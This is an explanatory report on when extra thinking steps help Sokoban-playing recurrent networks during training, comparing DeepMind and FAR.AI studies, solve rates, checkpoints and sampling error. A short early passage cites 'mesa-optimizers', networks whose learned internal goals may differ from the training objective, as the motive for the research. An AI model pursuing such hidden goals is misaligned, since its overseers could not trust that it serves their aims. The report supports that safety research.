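# When extra thinking steps start to help Sokoban-playing recurrent networks during training, and how the gain changes

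## Background: Sokoban, the network and thinking steps

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target square. It is a common test of planning because a push that looks convenient now can make the level impossible later. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) trained a neural network to play Sokoban by trial and error. They then held the player still for a few steps at the start of each level, which gave the trained network extra computation before its first move. These pauses raised the share of levels it solved in a difficult set by about five percentage points, although it had not been forced to pause during training.

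What we know about when the benefit first appears and how it changes comes from two later groups, who trained networks of the same design and also tested copies saved partway through training. Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, replicated the DeepMind network at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and revised their paper in 2025. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained another network for a much shorter time and looked for plans inside it.

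The timing of this benefit matters to people who study whether networks can learn to search internally. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues connect internal search to "mesa-optimizers", AI systems that have learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. Those goals may differ from the training objective. If a benefit from extra time is a sign that a network has begun to search, researchers can use the benefit's first appearance to choose which saved copies of the network to examine.

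### The puzzle

The player moves one square up, down, left or right at a time. Walking into a box pushes it one square in the same direction if the square beyond it is free. If a wall or another box is in the way, neither the player nor the box moves. The player cannot pull boxes.

Mistakes in Sokoban can be permanent because the player cannot pull boxes. A box in a corner is stuck there, since the player would have to stand where one of the walls is to push it out, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. A box against a wall can only be pushed along that wall. Even pushing a box onto a target can make the level unsolvable if the box then blocks the only route to another target. The game gives no signal when a level becomes unsolvable, and the player can keep moving until time runs out.

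*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the FAR.AI network, notes that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete. This means that, on boards of arbitrary size, it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known method stays fast as the boards grow. Ordinary search can solve the small boards in these experiments. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues ran A*, a conventional search program, on their levels, and it took from a few seconds to 15 minutes per level on one processor.

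### The levels

All three groups used Boxoban, a collection of computer-generated levels released by DeepMind (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2018, *boxoban levels*). Each level is a 10×10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The outer ring is always wall, which leaves an 8×8 area to play in. The collection has three difficulty sets, "unfiltered", "medium" and "hard".

Unfiltered levels come directly from a level generator, and 900,000 of them are for training. Guez and colleagues made the other two sets, medium and hard, by using trained networks as filters. For the medium set, they used a DRC(1,1), the smallest member of the network family explained below, with its memory reset at every move. This network solved around 95% of unfiltered levels. They then generated new levels and kept those it failed to solve in ten attempts. There are 450,000 medium levels for training and 50,000 held out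 (the 2019 paper calls these a test set, but they are labelled "validation" in the released files). For the hard set, they trained a stronger network, a DRC(3,3), on a mixture of unfiltered and medium levels until it solved about 85%. From a separate batch of medium levels, they then took the first 3,332 that this network failed to solve in ten attempts.

A level counts as "medium" if a network without memory repeatedly failed to solve it. Such a network has to choose each move from a single pass over the current board, so the medium set should contain many levels where one pass is too little and where one would expect extra computation to help. A gain on medium levels is therefore little evidence of the gain on Sokoban levels in general. The easier sets still contain occasional difficult levels, as Garriga-Alonso and colleagues point out, because nobody removed them.

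The agents whose gains this report covers trained only on unfiltered levels, so medium and hard levels are harder than most of their training levels.

### The network, one move at a time

The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which keeps an internal state and updates it as new input arrives. In a ConvLSTM, that state is a grid with a set of numbers for each square of the board (32 channels per layer in these networks). Each square's numbers are updated using 3×3 filters that cover the square and its neighbours, with the same weights across the board. DRC(D,N) stacks D of these layers and runs the whole stack N times per move. Each run is called a *tick*. DRC(3,3), which has three layers and runs three ticks per move, is the main subject of all three papers.

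Here is what happens between the arrival of a board and the choice of a move:

1. An encoder, made of convolutional layers, turns the picture of the board into a grid of numbers, $i_t$.
2. The first ConvLSTM layer combines $i_t$ with its own previous state and with the previous output of the third layer, and updates its state.
3. The second layer does the same with $i_t$, its own previous state and the first layer's new output. The third layer then does it with the second layer's output. That completes one tick.
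4. The stack runs twice more, with the same weights and the same $i_t$.
5. A small fully connected network reads the third layer's final output and produces two things: a probability for each possible move (the policy) and an estimate of how much reward is still to come (the value).

After the player makes the move, the network receives the new board and starts the next cycle from its state at the end of the last tick. This state isn't reset until the level ends, so computation done before one move is available for the next.

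Within a layer, the update is the usual LSTM one. The layer has a cell state $c$ and an output $h$, and, writing $\odot$ for multiplication number by number,

$$c_{\text{new}} = a \odot c_{\text{old}} + b \odot u, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = o \odot \tanh(c_{\text{new}}).$$

Here $u$ is the candidate new content, $a$ sets how much of the old content stays, $b$ sets how much of the new content enters, and $o$ sets how much of the result the layer passes on. The network computes all four at every tick by applying its filters to the layer's inputs.

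Write $s$ for the cell states and outputs of all three layers together, and $f$ for one tick. Then the computation for one move of DRC(3,3) is

$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t).$$

Taufeeque and colleagues count three ticks of three layers as nine layers of computation in sequence per move. A rough reason more ticks could help is that a 3×3 filter carries information one square per layer, or three squares per tick, while a box's route may cross the board and turn several times. The designers also added a shortcut, "pool-and-inject", which summarises each channel over the whole board and feeds the summary back to every square at the next tick. When Guez and colleagues removed it, the network learned more slowly at first but ended up just as good.

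By the standards of current AI this is a tiny network. The FAR.AI version has 1.29 million parameters. (The 2019 paper lists about 2.04 million for DRC(3,3). Garriga-Alonso and colleagues asked its authors, who confirmed that the two networks are of comparable size and that some of the printed figures were typographical errors.)

### Thinking steps

A *thinking step* is a step at the start of a level in which the network receives the same board again and updates its state, but the player does not move. Because the board is unchanged, so is the encoded input. Call it $i_1$, and write $f^n$ for $n$ ticks in a row on that input. Without thinking steps, the state behind the first move is

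$$s_1 = f^3(s_0).$$

With $k$ thinking steps, the network picks its first move from the state $f^{3k+3}(s_0)$. Each thinking step adds three ticks, so with five of them the first move comes after 18 ticks instead of 3. The extra ticks change this state and, because the state carries over, the states from which the network picks later moves. The weights stay the same, and the network gets no new information about the level.

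The groups produced the pause in slightly different ways. Guez and colleagues replaced the network's chosen action with one that does nothing, up to ten times. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues fed in the first observation up to 16 times before letting the network act. Bush and colleagues forced the player to stay put for five steps. These methods are equivalent for the network, which receives the same observation throughout the pause.

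However, comparing networks by thinking steps can be misleading when they have different numbers of layers or ticks per step. Bush and colleagues also trained DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1). Five thinking steps are 15 ticks for DRC(3,3), 45 for DRC(1,9) and 5 for DRC(9,1), but all three networks perform 45 layer updates in that time. DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick per step, performs 5.

### Training without a model

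The training method is model-free actor-critic reinforcement learning. The network plays levels and collects rewards: +10 for finishing a level, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and a small penalty for every step. A discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, so the quantity to maximise from time $t$ onwards is the return $G_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma^{t'-t} R_{t'}$, where $R_{t'}$ is the reward at time $t'$. The value output (the critic) learns to predict this return. The policy output (the actor) changes in proportion to

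$$(g_t - v_t)\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t),$$

where $g_t$ is an estimate of the return from actual play, $v_t$ is the critic's prediction, and $\pi(a_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the move it made. If things went better than predicted, that move becomes more likely in similar positions, and if they went worse it becomes less likely. "Model-free" means that the design has no component for predicting the next board and no search procedure that a programmer wrote. Any looking ahead has to develop in the weights because it brings in reward.

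All three groups used IMPALA, a system in which many copies of the player generate games in parallel while a learner updates the weights. IMPALA corrects for games played with slightly outdated weights. The groups' other settings were less similar than one might expect from the shared design.

| | Guez and colleagues | Garriga-Alonso and colleagues | Bush and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training length (environment steps) | 1 to 2 billion | 2.003 billion | 250 million |
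| Learning rate | 0.0004, falling to 0 over 1.5 billion steps | 0.0004, falling linearly to 0.000004 at the end | 0.0004, falling linearly to 0 |
| Batch | 32 sequences of 20 steps | 20 steps from each of 256 environments | 16 sequences of 20 steps |
| Penalty per step | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Discount factor | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Input | 80×80 colour image | 10×10 colour image, one pixel per square | 8×8 grid, seven symbolic channels |

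An *environment step* is one move in the game, and everyone reports training length in these steps. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues meant to train for two billion steps, but they carried over a wrongly rounded number and trained for 2.003 billion. They noticed the error after training had finished.

The tenfold difference in step penalty matters most. Over 120 moves, roughly the limit for a level, the FAR.AI agent loses 12 points, more than the bonus for finishing, while the other two agents lose 1.2. With a higher penalty, an agent loses more points when it walks in circles to gain time before committing to a push. But delay also reduces the value of later rewards through the discount, which is the same for all three agents. At 0.97 per step, a finishing bonus of 10 is worth about 4.0 now if it is 30 moves away and about 3.4 if it is 35 moves away.

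### Why step counts do not line up

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the network's weights saved at a given point in training. Bush and colleagues collected one every million steps for the first 50 million. The FAR.AI networks are available in a public repository, *Trained learned planners*, where each checkpoint's name includes its step count. There are several reasons not to treat checkpoints from different runs as the same age just because both were saved at 50 million steps.

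The runs differ in their number of weight updates. The papers seem to describe learners that use each stretch of play once and make one update per batch. If so, the DeepMind run updated its weights every 640 steps, the Bush run every 320 and the FAR.AI run every 5,120. After 50 million steps, that makes roughly 78,000 updates for DeepMind, 156,000 for Bush and just under 10,000 for FAR.AI. The Bush network's training was therefore rather different from the FAR.AI network's, but sixteen times as many updates did not put it sixteen times further along, because larger batches give less noisy updates.

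The learning rates also differ. The Bush schedule completes its decline in 250 million steps, so at 200 million its learning rate is 0.00008, while the FAR.AI run's is still 0.00036. The inputs differ too. The DeepMind network had to learn to recognise boxes and walls in an 80×80 picture, whereas the Bush run used symbolic input that already labels them.

Huang, Weng and colleagues (2024) showed in *Cleanba* that the usual arrangement of parallel players and a learner can give results that are hard to reproduce even with the settings held fixed. The FAR.AI training code builds on their software, which they designed to fix this, but Garriga-Alonso and colleagues still found the DeepMind results hard to match. Their learning curves are compatible with the originals for DRC(3,3) but not for DRC(1,1). Success rates varied widely across five random seeds and fluctuated over time. An earlier replication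 by another group learned considerably more slowly than the original and peaked lower.

Comparing checkpoints from the same run avoids most of these problems. Across runs, a step count shows only roughly how far training has progressed. If something appears tens of millions of steps earlier in one run than in another, different settings could easily be the reason.

### Measuring the gain

The *solve rate* is the percentage of a set of levels that the agent completes within the time limit, and the *baseline* is the solve rate without thinking steps. The *net gain* for a given number of thinking steps is the solve rate with them minus the baseline.

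Suppose an agent solves 600 of 1,000 medium levels when it starts moving at once. With five thinking steps, it solves 70 levels that it failed before and fails 30 that it solved before, so it now solves 640. Its solve rate rises from a baseline of 60% to 64%, a net gain of 4 percentage points. The *gross gain* counts only the 70 new successes, which gives 7 points. It can never be negative, so it can't show when thinking steps reduce the solve rate.

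Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call the net gain the "planning effect". For DRC(3,3), they compute it as the solve rate at eight thinking steps minus the solve rate at none. For DRC(1,1), they replace the eight-step rate with the best solve rate at any number of thinking steps they tested. This second method overstates the gain a little, since the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be high partly by chance.

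Sampling noise makes it harder to track the gain through training than to show that the gain exists. In the example above, the net gain comes from the 100 levels whose outcome changed, and its standard error is about 1 percentage point. With the same proportions on 50,000 levels, the standard error would be about 0.14 points. Bush and colleagues tested each checkpoint on 1,000 medium levels, so a change of about one point between consecutive checkpoints could be chance. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues ran their finished network on all 50,000 held-out medium levels, where a one-point difference is much larger than the sampling error.

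## Tests on fully trained agents

Guez and colleagues introduced the forced pause at the start of a level as a test for planning. Many definitions of planning require looking ahead with an explicit model of the game, which their network lacks, but they preferred to judge the network by its behaviour. They argued that a planner should handle unfamiliar situations well, learn from little data, and make good use of extra time. They used the pause to measure the third of these abilities.

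### The 2019 test

Guez and colleagues tested networks that had finished training on unfiltered levels. Five networks each played the same 5,000 medium levels with pauses of up to ten steps, and the pause raised the solve rate of the DRC networks by about 5 percentage points. (When Garriga-Alonso and colleagues compare this with their own result, they put it at 4.5.)

One network in the comparison, an ordinary fully connected LSTM called LSTM(1,1), did not improve. It is also recurrent, but it compresses the whole board into a list of 200 numbers. Its lack of improvement counts against one explanation of the DRC result, that any recurrent network needs a few steps at the start of a level for its state to settle.

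This comparison doesn't show which difference between the networks matters, because fully connected LSTMs are also much worse at Sokoban. After a billion training steps, the larger LSTM(3,3) solved 74% of unfiltered levels, while DRC(3,3) solved 99%. A network that plays badly may have nothing worth refining during a pause, whatever its layout.

### The replication on 50,000 levels

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues repeated the test with ten times as many levels. They ran their fully trained DRC(3,3) on all 50,000 held-out medium levels with 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 16 thinking steps. The network solved 76.6% of the levels with no thinking steps and 81.3% with six, the best result. With more than six steps, it did slightly worse than with six but still better than with none.

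A ResNet trained for comparison, which has no memory and processes each board from scratch, solved 59.4% of the same levels, even though it has more than twice as many parameters as the DRC. The DRC was already 17 points ahead without extra thinking time, and the extra time added fewer than 5 more.

The rise in the solve rate hides a good deal of movement in both directions. Here is what happened to the levels when the network had six thinking steps instead of none (the counts follow from the published percentages, so they are approximate):

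| Outcome with six thinking steps | Percentage of levels | Number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, but failed without them | 6.87 | 3,435 |
| Failed, but solved without them | 2.23 | 1,115 |
| Solved both times, higher return | 18.98 | 9,490 |
| Solved both times, same return | 50.16 | 25,080 |
| Solved both times, lower return | 5.26 | 2,630 |
| Failed both times, same or higher return | 15.14 | 7,570 |
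| Failed both times, lower return | 1.36 | 680 |

These are percentages of all 50,000 levels and add up to 100. (One sentence in the paper mistakenly describes the 6.87% as a share of the previously unsolved levels.) The gross gain is 6.87 points, and the net gain is 6.87 − 2.23 = 4.64 points, which matches the rise from 76.6% to 81.3% apart from rounding.

Without extra thinking steps, the network failed 23.37% of the levels and solved the other 76.63%. Adding six thinking steps turned 29% of the failures into successes and about 3% of the successes into failures. The extra steps were therefore about ten times as likely to change the outcome of a failed level as that of a solved one.

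The choice between gross and net gain matters when comparing studies. Here the gross gain is nearly 50% larger than the net gain. The gross gain can also be positive when thinking steps merely disturb the network, so that it wins as many levels as it loses. Bush and colleagues use a gross count for their training checkpoints, so a small positive number there is weak evidence that the agent benefits from extra time.

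The return did not change on most of the levels the network solved both times. Where it did change, it usually rose because the network finished in fewer moves. The 5.26% with lower returns include a level where the pause led the network to start with a different box. It then had to walk back for the box it would otherwise have put on a target first. The rest of its solution was the same.

### Sampling error

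Garriga-Alonso and colleagues do not give a standard error for the net gain, but their table contains enough to calculate one. Score each level +1 if thinking steps turn a failure into a success, −1 if they do the reverse, and 0 if the outcome stays the same. The net gain is the average score. Write $p_+$ for the fraction of levels won, $p_-$ for the fraction lost and $n$ for the number of levels. The standard error is then

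$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_+ + p_- - (p_+ - p_-)^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0687 + 0.0223 - 0.0464^2}{n}} \approx \frac{0.298}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 50,000 levels, the standard error of the net gain is about 0.13 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 4.4 to 4.9 points. With the 5,000 levels of the 2019 test, the standard error would be about 0.4 points for a single network. With the 1,000 levels that Bush and colleagues used, it would be about 0.9 points, and the interval around the same gain would be about 2.8 to 6.5 points.

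The network plays the same levels in both conditions, so differences in difficulty between levels cancel out in the formula. If the two solve rates came from separate random sets of 50,000 levels, the standard error would be about 0.26 points, twice as large.

These standard errors cover only the choice of levels, not differences between networks trained from different random seeds. The gain of 4.64 points is about 35 standard errors from zero, so chance in the choice of levels cannot explain it. But that gain comes from one network, which the researchers picked from five, so it is much less certain how much the final gain varies between training runs.

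### When more steps stop helping

The decline after six steps shows that extra thinking steps can hurt, even if they let the network continue a search.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues saw the same thing on levels from outside Boxoban, many of them with larger boards. They ran the network on 23 collections with 2 to 128 thinking steps, doubling the number each time. The network solved one level with 0 to 16 thinking steps but failed with 32 or more. It solved another only with 128.

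The results for whole collections are harder to use. On "Dimitri & Yorick", a set of 61 small levels made for children, the solve rate rose from 86.9% to 93.4% with a pause of two thinking steps, but that is only four more levels. The paper also reports the best result from all the pauses it tried, which can never be lower than the result without a pause. The network solved at least one level in 17 collections. Of these, 6 showed no improvement at any pause length, 6 did best with a pause of two or four steps, and 5 did best with 16 or more.

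There are at least two possible reasons for the decline. The network may have finished whatever useful work it could do on a board after about six steps, leaving only the disturbance. Or its state may drift during a long pause into conditions that were rare in training, where the board usually changes after a few moves. In a possibly related result, Bush and colleagues found that their network, when shown boards with no player, sometimes formed a plan for the boxes and then lost it entirely many steps later.

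### Which levels benefit

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues checked whether the network needs more thinking steps on harder levels. They grouped the medium levels by the number of thinking steps at which the network first solved them, then used their A* search program to find the shortest solution to each level and compared the average length across groups. Levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer solutions.

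They also measured difficulty by the number of board positions that A* had to expand (follow one move further) before it found a solution. The link was weak with this measure, and noisy for small numbers of thinking steps. They guess that different levels are difficult for the network and for A*. A* used a simple estimate to decide which positions to expand, the distance in squares from each box to its nearest target, ignoring walls. When that estimate is badly wrong, A* has to expand many positions, but a network with better rules of thumb may solve the level easily. The length of the shortest solution doesn't depend on any such rule.

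The smaller DRC(1,1) also gains from thinking steps, but the levels it solves with more of them do not have longer solutions on average. The extra thinking steps seem to help it avoid some mistakes but not handle longer solutions.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suspected that some of the network's mistakes came from greed. It would start moving as soon as it found a way to get some of the boxes onto targets, and those moves would make the remaining boxes impossible to place. To test this, they recorded how many moves the network took to get its first, second, third and fourth box onto a target. Across all levels, all four times fell with more thinking steps, as expected if the network wasted fewer moves. But on the levels that it failed without thinking steps and solved with six, the first three boxes arrived later with the thinking steps, and only the fourth arrived sooner.

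The delay to the first three boxes is more informative than the result for the fourth. The network stopped rushing its early boxes on exactly the levels it solved only with thinking steps. Without those steps it failed all these levels, so a fourth box could reach a target only if another box had come off one. The average for the fourth box without thinking steps may therefore be based on few levels.

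One of the medium levels shows the mistake in detail. Call the boxes A, B, C and D, and their targets a, b, c and d. Without thinking steps, the network plays like this:

1. It pushes C one square to the right.
2. It goes back and pushes A towards a.
3. By now B can no longer reach b, so the level is lost.
4. It pushes C onto c and D onto d, and then stays more or less where it is until time runs out.

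With six thinking steps, it pushes A onto a first. That leaves room to get B onto b, and it solves the level. The difference lies in which box it moves first. (The researchers chose this level as an illustration from the first ten of its kind, so it shows what can happen and not how often.)

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that acting quickly could earn more reward on average, since every move is penalized. This might explain why two billion steps of training left such an avoidable mistake in place. A rough calculation with their rewards supports the idea. Waiting for six steps loses 0.6 points. Rescuing a level gains around 20 points: 10 for finishing, 1 for the last box, and up to 9 in avoided step penalties if the solution takes 30 moves instead of running to the limit of 120. But the network solves 99.3% of unfiltered test levels without any pause, so waiting on every level could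 rescue at most 0.7% of them. That would add about 0.14 points per level, well below the 0.6 lost by waiting. The calculation ignores discounting and any moves that the pause would save later, and it doesn't apply to a network that waits only when it needs to. Still, always pausing for six steps would probably have lowered the reward on levels like those in training.

### Levels that punish a hasty first push

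Medium levels differ from one another in many ways at once, so tests on them can't show what the agent uses the extra time for. Bush and colleagues built levels by hand in which they could vary one feature. Their fully trained agent also benefits from thinking steps on Boxoban levels.

Each level has a corridor with a single entrance, and the entrance square is a target. A box stands next to that target, with the player beside the box. Another box and another target are at the far end of the corridor. The obvious first move is to push the near box onto the entrance target, which earns a point immediately but seals the corridor, so the player can never reach the far box and the level is lost. The right approach is to push the near box out of the way, enter the corridor, fill the far target, and then fill the entrance target.

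Bush and colleagues made versions of these levels with corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, with 80 levels of each length. The entrance looks the same in all of them, but the distance between the first push and the reason not to make it changes. They counted how many thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half the levels of each length. The last column gives the number of ticks the network has run by its first move.

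| Corridor length in squares | Thinking steps needed | Ticks before the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 14 | 3 | 12 |

(The paper's text gives the second length as 4, but the set has no corridors of that length.)

The network needs one more thinking step for every four squares of corridor. This would be expected if it works out a path square by square and cannot detect the danger until the path reaches the entrance. Readings of the network's internal plan during the pause fit this account, with the path growing backwards from the far end. The network is also capable of this speed, since its filters can carry information up to nine squares per thinking step.

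A pause might simply make the agent more cautious about its first push, but then corridor length shouldn't matter, since the first push is the same. The agent may also fail long corridors more often because they are less familiar from training, but it is harder to see why unfamiliarity would go away in proportion to the number of thinking steps. I think the weak point is the coarse measurement. It uses four lengths, one threshold and a whole number of steps, so the straight line in the table shouldn't be taken too literally.

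The second set contains 200 levels, which Bush and colleagues call "Cutoff" levels. They follow nearly the same design as the first set, with corridors of varying length. The agent solved none of them without thinking steps and the vast majority with enough thinking steps. This gain is far larger than the 4.64 points on medium levels, but the researchers designed all of these levels so that the tempting first push makes them unsolvable. The 200 levels are also 25 designs in eight orientations each, so they provide less independent evidence than 200 separate designs would.

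Bush and colleagues used cutoff levels to check more directly what the pause provides. They had trained linear probes, simple models that extract a given piece of information from a network's activations. One probe detects which squares the player will step onto, and from which direction, by matching a particular pattern of 32 numbers at each square. When the researchers added the pattern for "the player will step here" to the network's state at the corridor entrance, the agent solved levels that it otherwise failed, even with no thinking steps. This worked very well in the network's second layer, and much better than adding random patterns of similar size. One piece of information about the corridor entrance can therefore replace the extra computation, at least on levels built around that one decision.

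### The missing dates

All these networks were fully trained, so the tests show only that the ability had appeared by the end of training. The agent of Bush and colleagues had it by 250 million environment steps, and the FAR.AI network by two billion. The net gain, 4.64 points at the end of training, could have appeared in the first few per cent and stayed level, grown slowly throughout, or been much larger at some point and then shrunk.

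The final test also cannot identify levels that the network once needed extra thinking steps to solve but later learned to solve without them. These levels count toward the 76.6% baseline, along with levels that never needed extra steps. Researchers have to run the same test on earlier training checkpoints to find these levels and tell the possible training histories apart.

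## Solve rates at checkpoints over two billion training steps

FAR.AI also ran the thinking-step test on checkpoints saved during training. The results are in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), an expanded version of Garriga-Alonso and colleagues' paper. The researchers took checkpoints of DRC(3,3) from across its 2.003 billion training steps and gave each one 0, 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 thinking steps at the start of a level. They tested the checkpoints on the 50,000 held-out medium levels and the 3,332 hard levels.

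One plot has a separate curve for each number of thinking steps, with the solve rate on medium levels against training time. A second plot has the net gain from eight thinking steps. Writing $S_k(t)$ for the solve rate with $k$ thinking steps at the checkpoint saved after $t$ training steps, this gain is

$$G_8(t) = S_8(t) - S_0(t).$$

### A steep rise and a slow decline

An untrained network solves practically nothing with or without a pause, so the gain starts at about zero. From there it goes through roughly three phases:

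| Training steps | Share of training | Gain on medium levels | Gain on hard levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 70 million | 3.5% | Rises steeply; most of the gain appears | Rises steeply; most of the gain appears |
| 70 to 200 million | 6.5% | Grows a little | Grows a little |
| 200 million to 2.003 billion | 90% | Falls slowly | Keeps rising or stays level (the descriptions differ) |

The medium curve falls after 200 million training steps, so its peak must have been higher than the finished network's gain of just under 4.64 points with eight thinking steps. Testing only the finished network would underestimate how much thinking steps helped it earlier in training.

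*Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a summary for general readers, describes the agent as "benefiting greatly from additional thinking time early in training" and says it "gradually learned to plan ahead" over two billion training steps. "Gradually" fairly describes the solve rate, which was still rising late in training, but not the gain from extra thinking steps.

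Seventy million steps is about 13,700 of the eventual 391,200 weight updates. It is also very roughly 0.6 to 2.3 million games, since FAR.AI cut each game off at a random point between 91 and 120 moves and the median training level takes 30 moves to solve. There were 900,000 training levels, so the network had met a typical level no more than two or three times. It had little opportunity to memorise levels before the gain appeared, and the test levels were new to it anyway.

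The learning rate was still about 96% of its starting value at 70 million steps and 90% at 200 million, so its decay can't explain why the rise stopped so early. The weights were still changing quickly, and the network went on to solve many more medium levels without pause.

### Two descriptions of the hard levels

The paper's descriptions of the gain on hard levels over the last 90% of training don't quite agree. In the plot's caption, Taufeeque and colleagues write that the gain "keeps increasing for the hard levels". In the main text of the 2024 version, they also write that after the first 70 million steps, the network benefits more from thinking steps on hard levels and less on medium ones. In the main text of the 2025 revision, they write that the gain on hard levels stabilizes after 200 million steps, but the caption still describes it as increasing.

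The revision also moves the turning point for medium levels from 70 million steps in the 2024 text to about 200 million, with the gain still growing slightly in between. In both versions, most of the gain appears by 70 million steps, and the gain on medium levels later shrinks.

"Increases" and "stabilizes" could easily describe the same curve if it rises slightly after 200 million steps and wobbles on the way. The hard set is small enough for sampling noise to matter here. If thinking steps change outcomes on hard levels about as often as they did on medium levels for the finished network, the standard error of the gain at one checkpoint is

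$$\frac{0.298}{\sqrt{3332}} \approx 0.52 \text{ percentage points},$$

against about 0.13 points for the medium set. For the difference between two checkpoints it is up to about 0.73 points on hard levels and 0.19 on medium levels, treating the errors at the two checkpoints as independent. A change of one point between 200 million and two billion steps would therefore be clear on medium levels and doubtful on hard ones. (A trend across many checkpoints is easier to establish than a difference between two, so a fitted slope with an error bar would be more use than either verb.)

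A cautious reading is that the gain on hard levels stayed about the same or grew, while the gain on medium levels declined. This difference matters because it means the network did not simply lose its ability to use a pause.

The hard set contains only levels that another DRC(3,3) had failed, so it includes many that this design struggles to solve without extra thinking steps. If some of those levels need only a little more computation, extra steps will look especially useful on them. The selection doesn't depend on the age of the FAR.AI checkpoint, so it better explains the size of the gain than its change over time.

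### Always measuring at eight steps

A fixed pause of eight steps keeps the measurement simple, but the best number of thinking steps may change during training. For example, a two-step pause might raise an early checkpoint's solve rate by two points, while an eight-step pause disturbs the network's state so much that the benefit disappears. Testing only the eight-step pause could then make the gain seem to appear later in training than it does.

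A shift in the best number of thinking steps could also produce a false decline. If eight steps were ideal at 200 million training steps but far too many at two billion, $G_8$ could fall even though the network might still benefit as much as ever from a shorter pause.

The test of the finished network mostly rules this out. Write $G^*(t)$ for the gain at the best number of thinking steps, which can't be smaller than $G_8(t)$. Comparing the peak $p$ with the end of training $e$ gives

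$$G^*(p) - G^*(e) \;\ge\; \big[G_8(p) - G_8(e)\big] - \big[G^*(e) - G_8(e)\big].$$

The left side is the fall in the best available gain. The first bracket on the right is the fall in the plotted gain, and the second is what the finished network loses by pausing for eight steps instead of its best number. That loss is small because the solve rate dropped only slightly beyond six steps, so the best available gain fell nearly as much as the plotted gain, or more. If the network did best with 12 or 16 steps at its peak, the plot understates the decline.

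This argument holds only if the plotted gain falls by clearly more than the difference between six and eight steps at the end of training. It also covers only medium levels, because the test of the finished network used those. On hard levels, the best pause might grow longer as the network improves, and measuring at a fixed eight steps would then miss part of an increase in the gain.

The separate solve-rate curves for medium levels allow a direct check, because the best gain at any checkpoint is the distance between the zero-step curve and the highest other curve. The checkpoint test included four and eight steps but not six, the best number for the finished network.

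### The smaller network and the best of several pauses

Taufeeque and colleagues made the same kind of plot for DRC(1,1), using only medium levels, and found a gain similar to that of DRC(3,3). So a network with one layer and one tick per move can also learn to use extra thinking steps.

The plot for this network shows $G^*$, the gain at the best number of thinking steps. A fixed eight steps would suit the network less well because they add only 8 layer updates for DRC(1,1), compared with 72 for DRC(3,3).

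Taking the best result at every checkpoint inflates the gain, because it nearly always selects an upward error. If a checkpoint doesn't benefit from thinking steps, its true gain is zero at 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 steps, but sampling noise might produce measured gains of −0.1, 0.2, 0.0, −0.2 and 0.1 points. These average zero, while the best is 0.2 points.

The size of this bias depends on the noise. If the true gain is the same at all five pause lengths, and each measured gain has standard error $\sigma$, the expected excess is about

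$$1.16\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors. They are correlated because all five gains use the same levels and the same baseline. With 50,000 levels and about as much noise as for the finished DRC(3,3), the bias is at most 0.15 percentage points. With 1,000 levels it could reach about 1.1 points. If one pause length is clearly better than the others, the bias is smaller, because noise then rarely changes which one wins.

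On the full medium set, the bias is too small to create a gain of several points. It also can't easily create a rise followed by a fall, since it adds a similar amount at every checkpoint. The very beginning of the curve is less reliable, because the measure can become positive there before the network benefits from thinking.

The best pause itself is much less reliable than the solve rate, especially on small sets of levels. The two versions of the paper provide an example from the finished DRC(3,3) on level collections from outside Boxoban. For "Dimitri & Yorick", the best pause was 16 steps in the 2024 version and 2 in the revision. It changed in 9 of the 17 collections where the network solved anything. (The solve rates without a pause often changed too, so the cause isn't just noise. These collections have between 16 and 155 levels, and on most of them one or two extra solutions can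 decide which pause wins.)

The similar gains don't show that the two networks use thinking steps equally well. DRC(1,1) starts from a lower solve rate, and the extra levels it solves are not longer than average, whereas those DRC(3,3) solves are. The medium set also favours DRC(1,1), because it consists of levels that a DRC(1,1) without memory failed to solve. That network lacked several ticks in a row on the same board, which thinking steps provide.

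Taufeeque and colleagues say that DRC(1,1) performs worse than the ResNet because it has fewer parameters, 0.99 million against 3.07 million. But DRC(3,3) is also much smaller than the ResNet and clearly outperforms it. Too little computation per move seems at least as good an explanation, and it would also explain why such a limited network benefits from extra thinking steps.

### One training run

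The gain curve for DRC(3,3) comes from one training run. The paper also has learning curves from five random seeds per architecture, but these plot ordinary solve rates, not the gain from extra thinking steps. Their solid line is the median of the five runs at each point in training, and the shaded band runs from the worst run to the best.

Taufeeque and colleagues picked one seed for DRC(3,3) and one for the ResNet for the results in the body of the paper, including the gain curve. The model card for *Trained learned planners* lists one "best" run for each architecture, including DRC(1,1), so the DRC(1,1) gain curve probably also comes from a single run.

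A second seed might peak at 100 million or 400 million steps, or decline much less. The gain at the end of training has more support, from the five networks of Guez and colleagues. But they didn't publish the gain at earlier checkpoints, so their result can't confirm the rise and fall.

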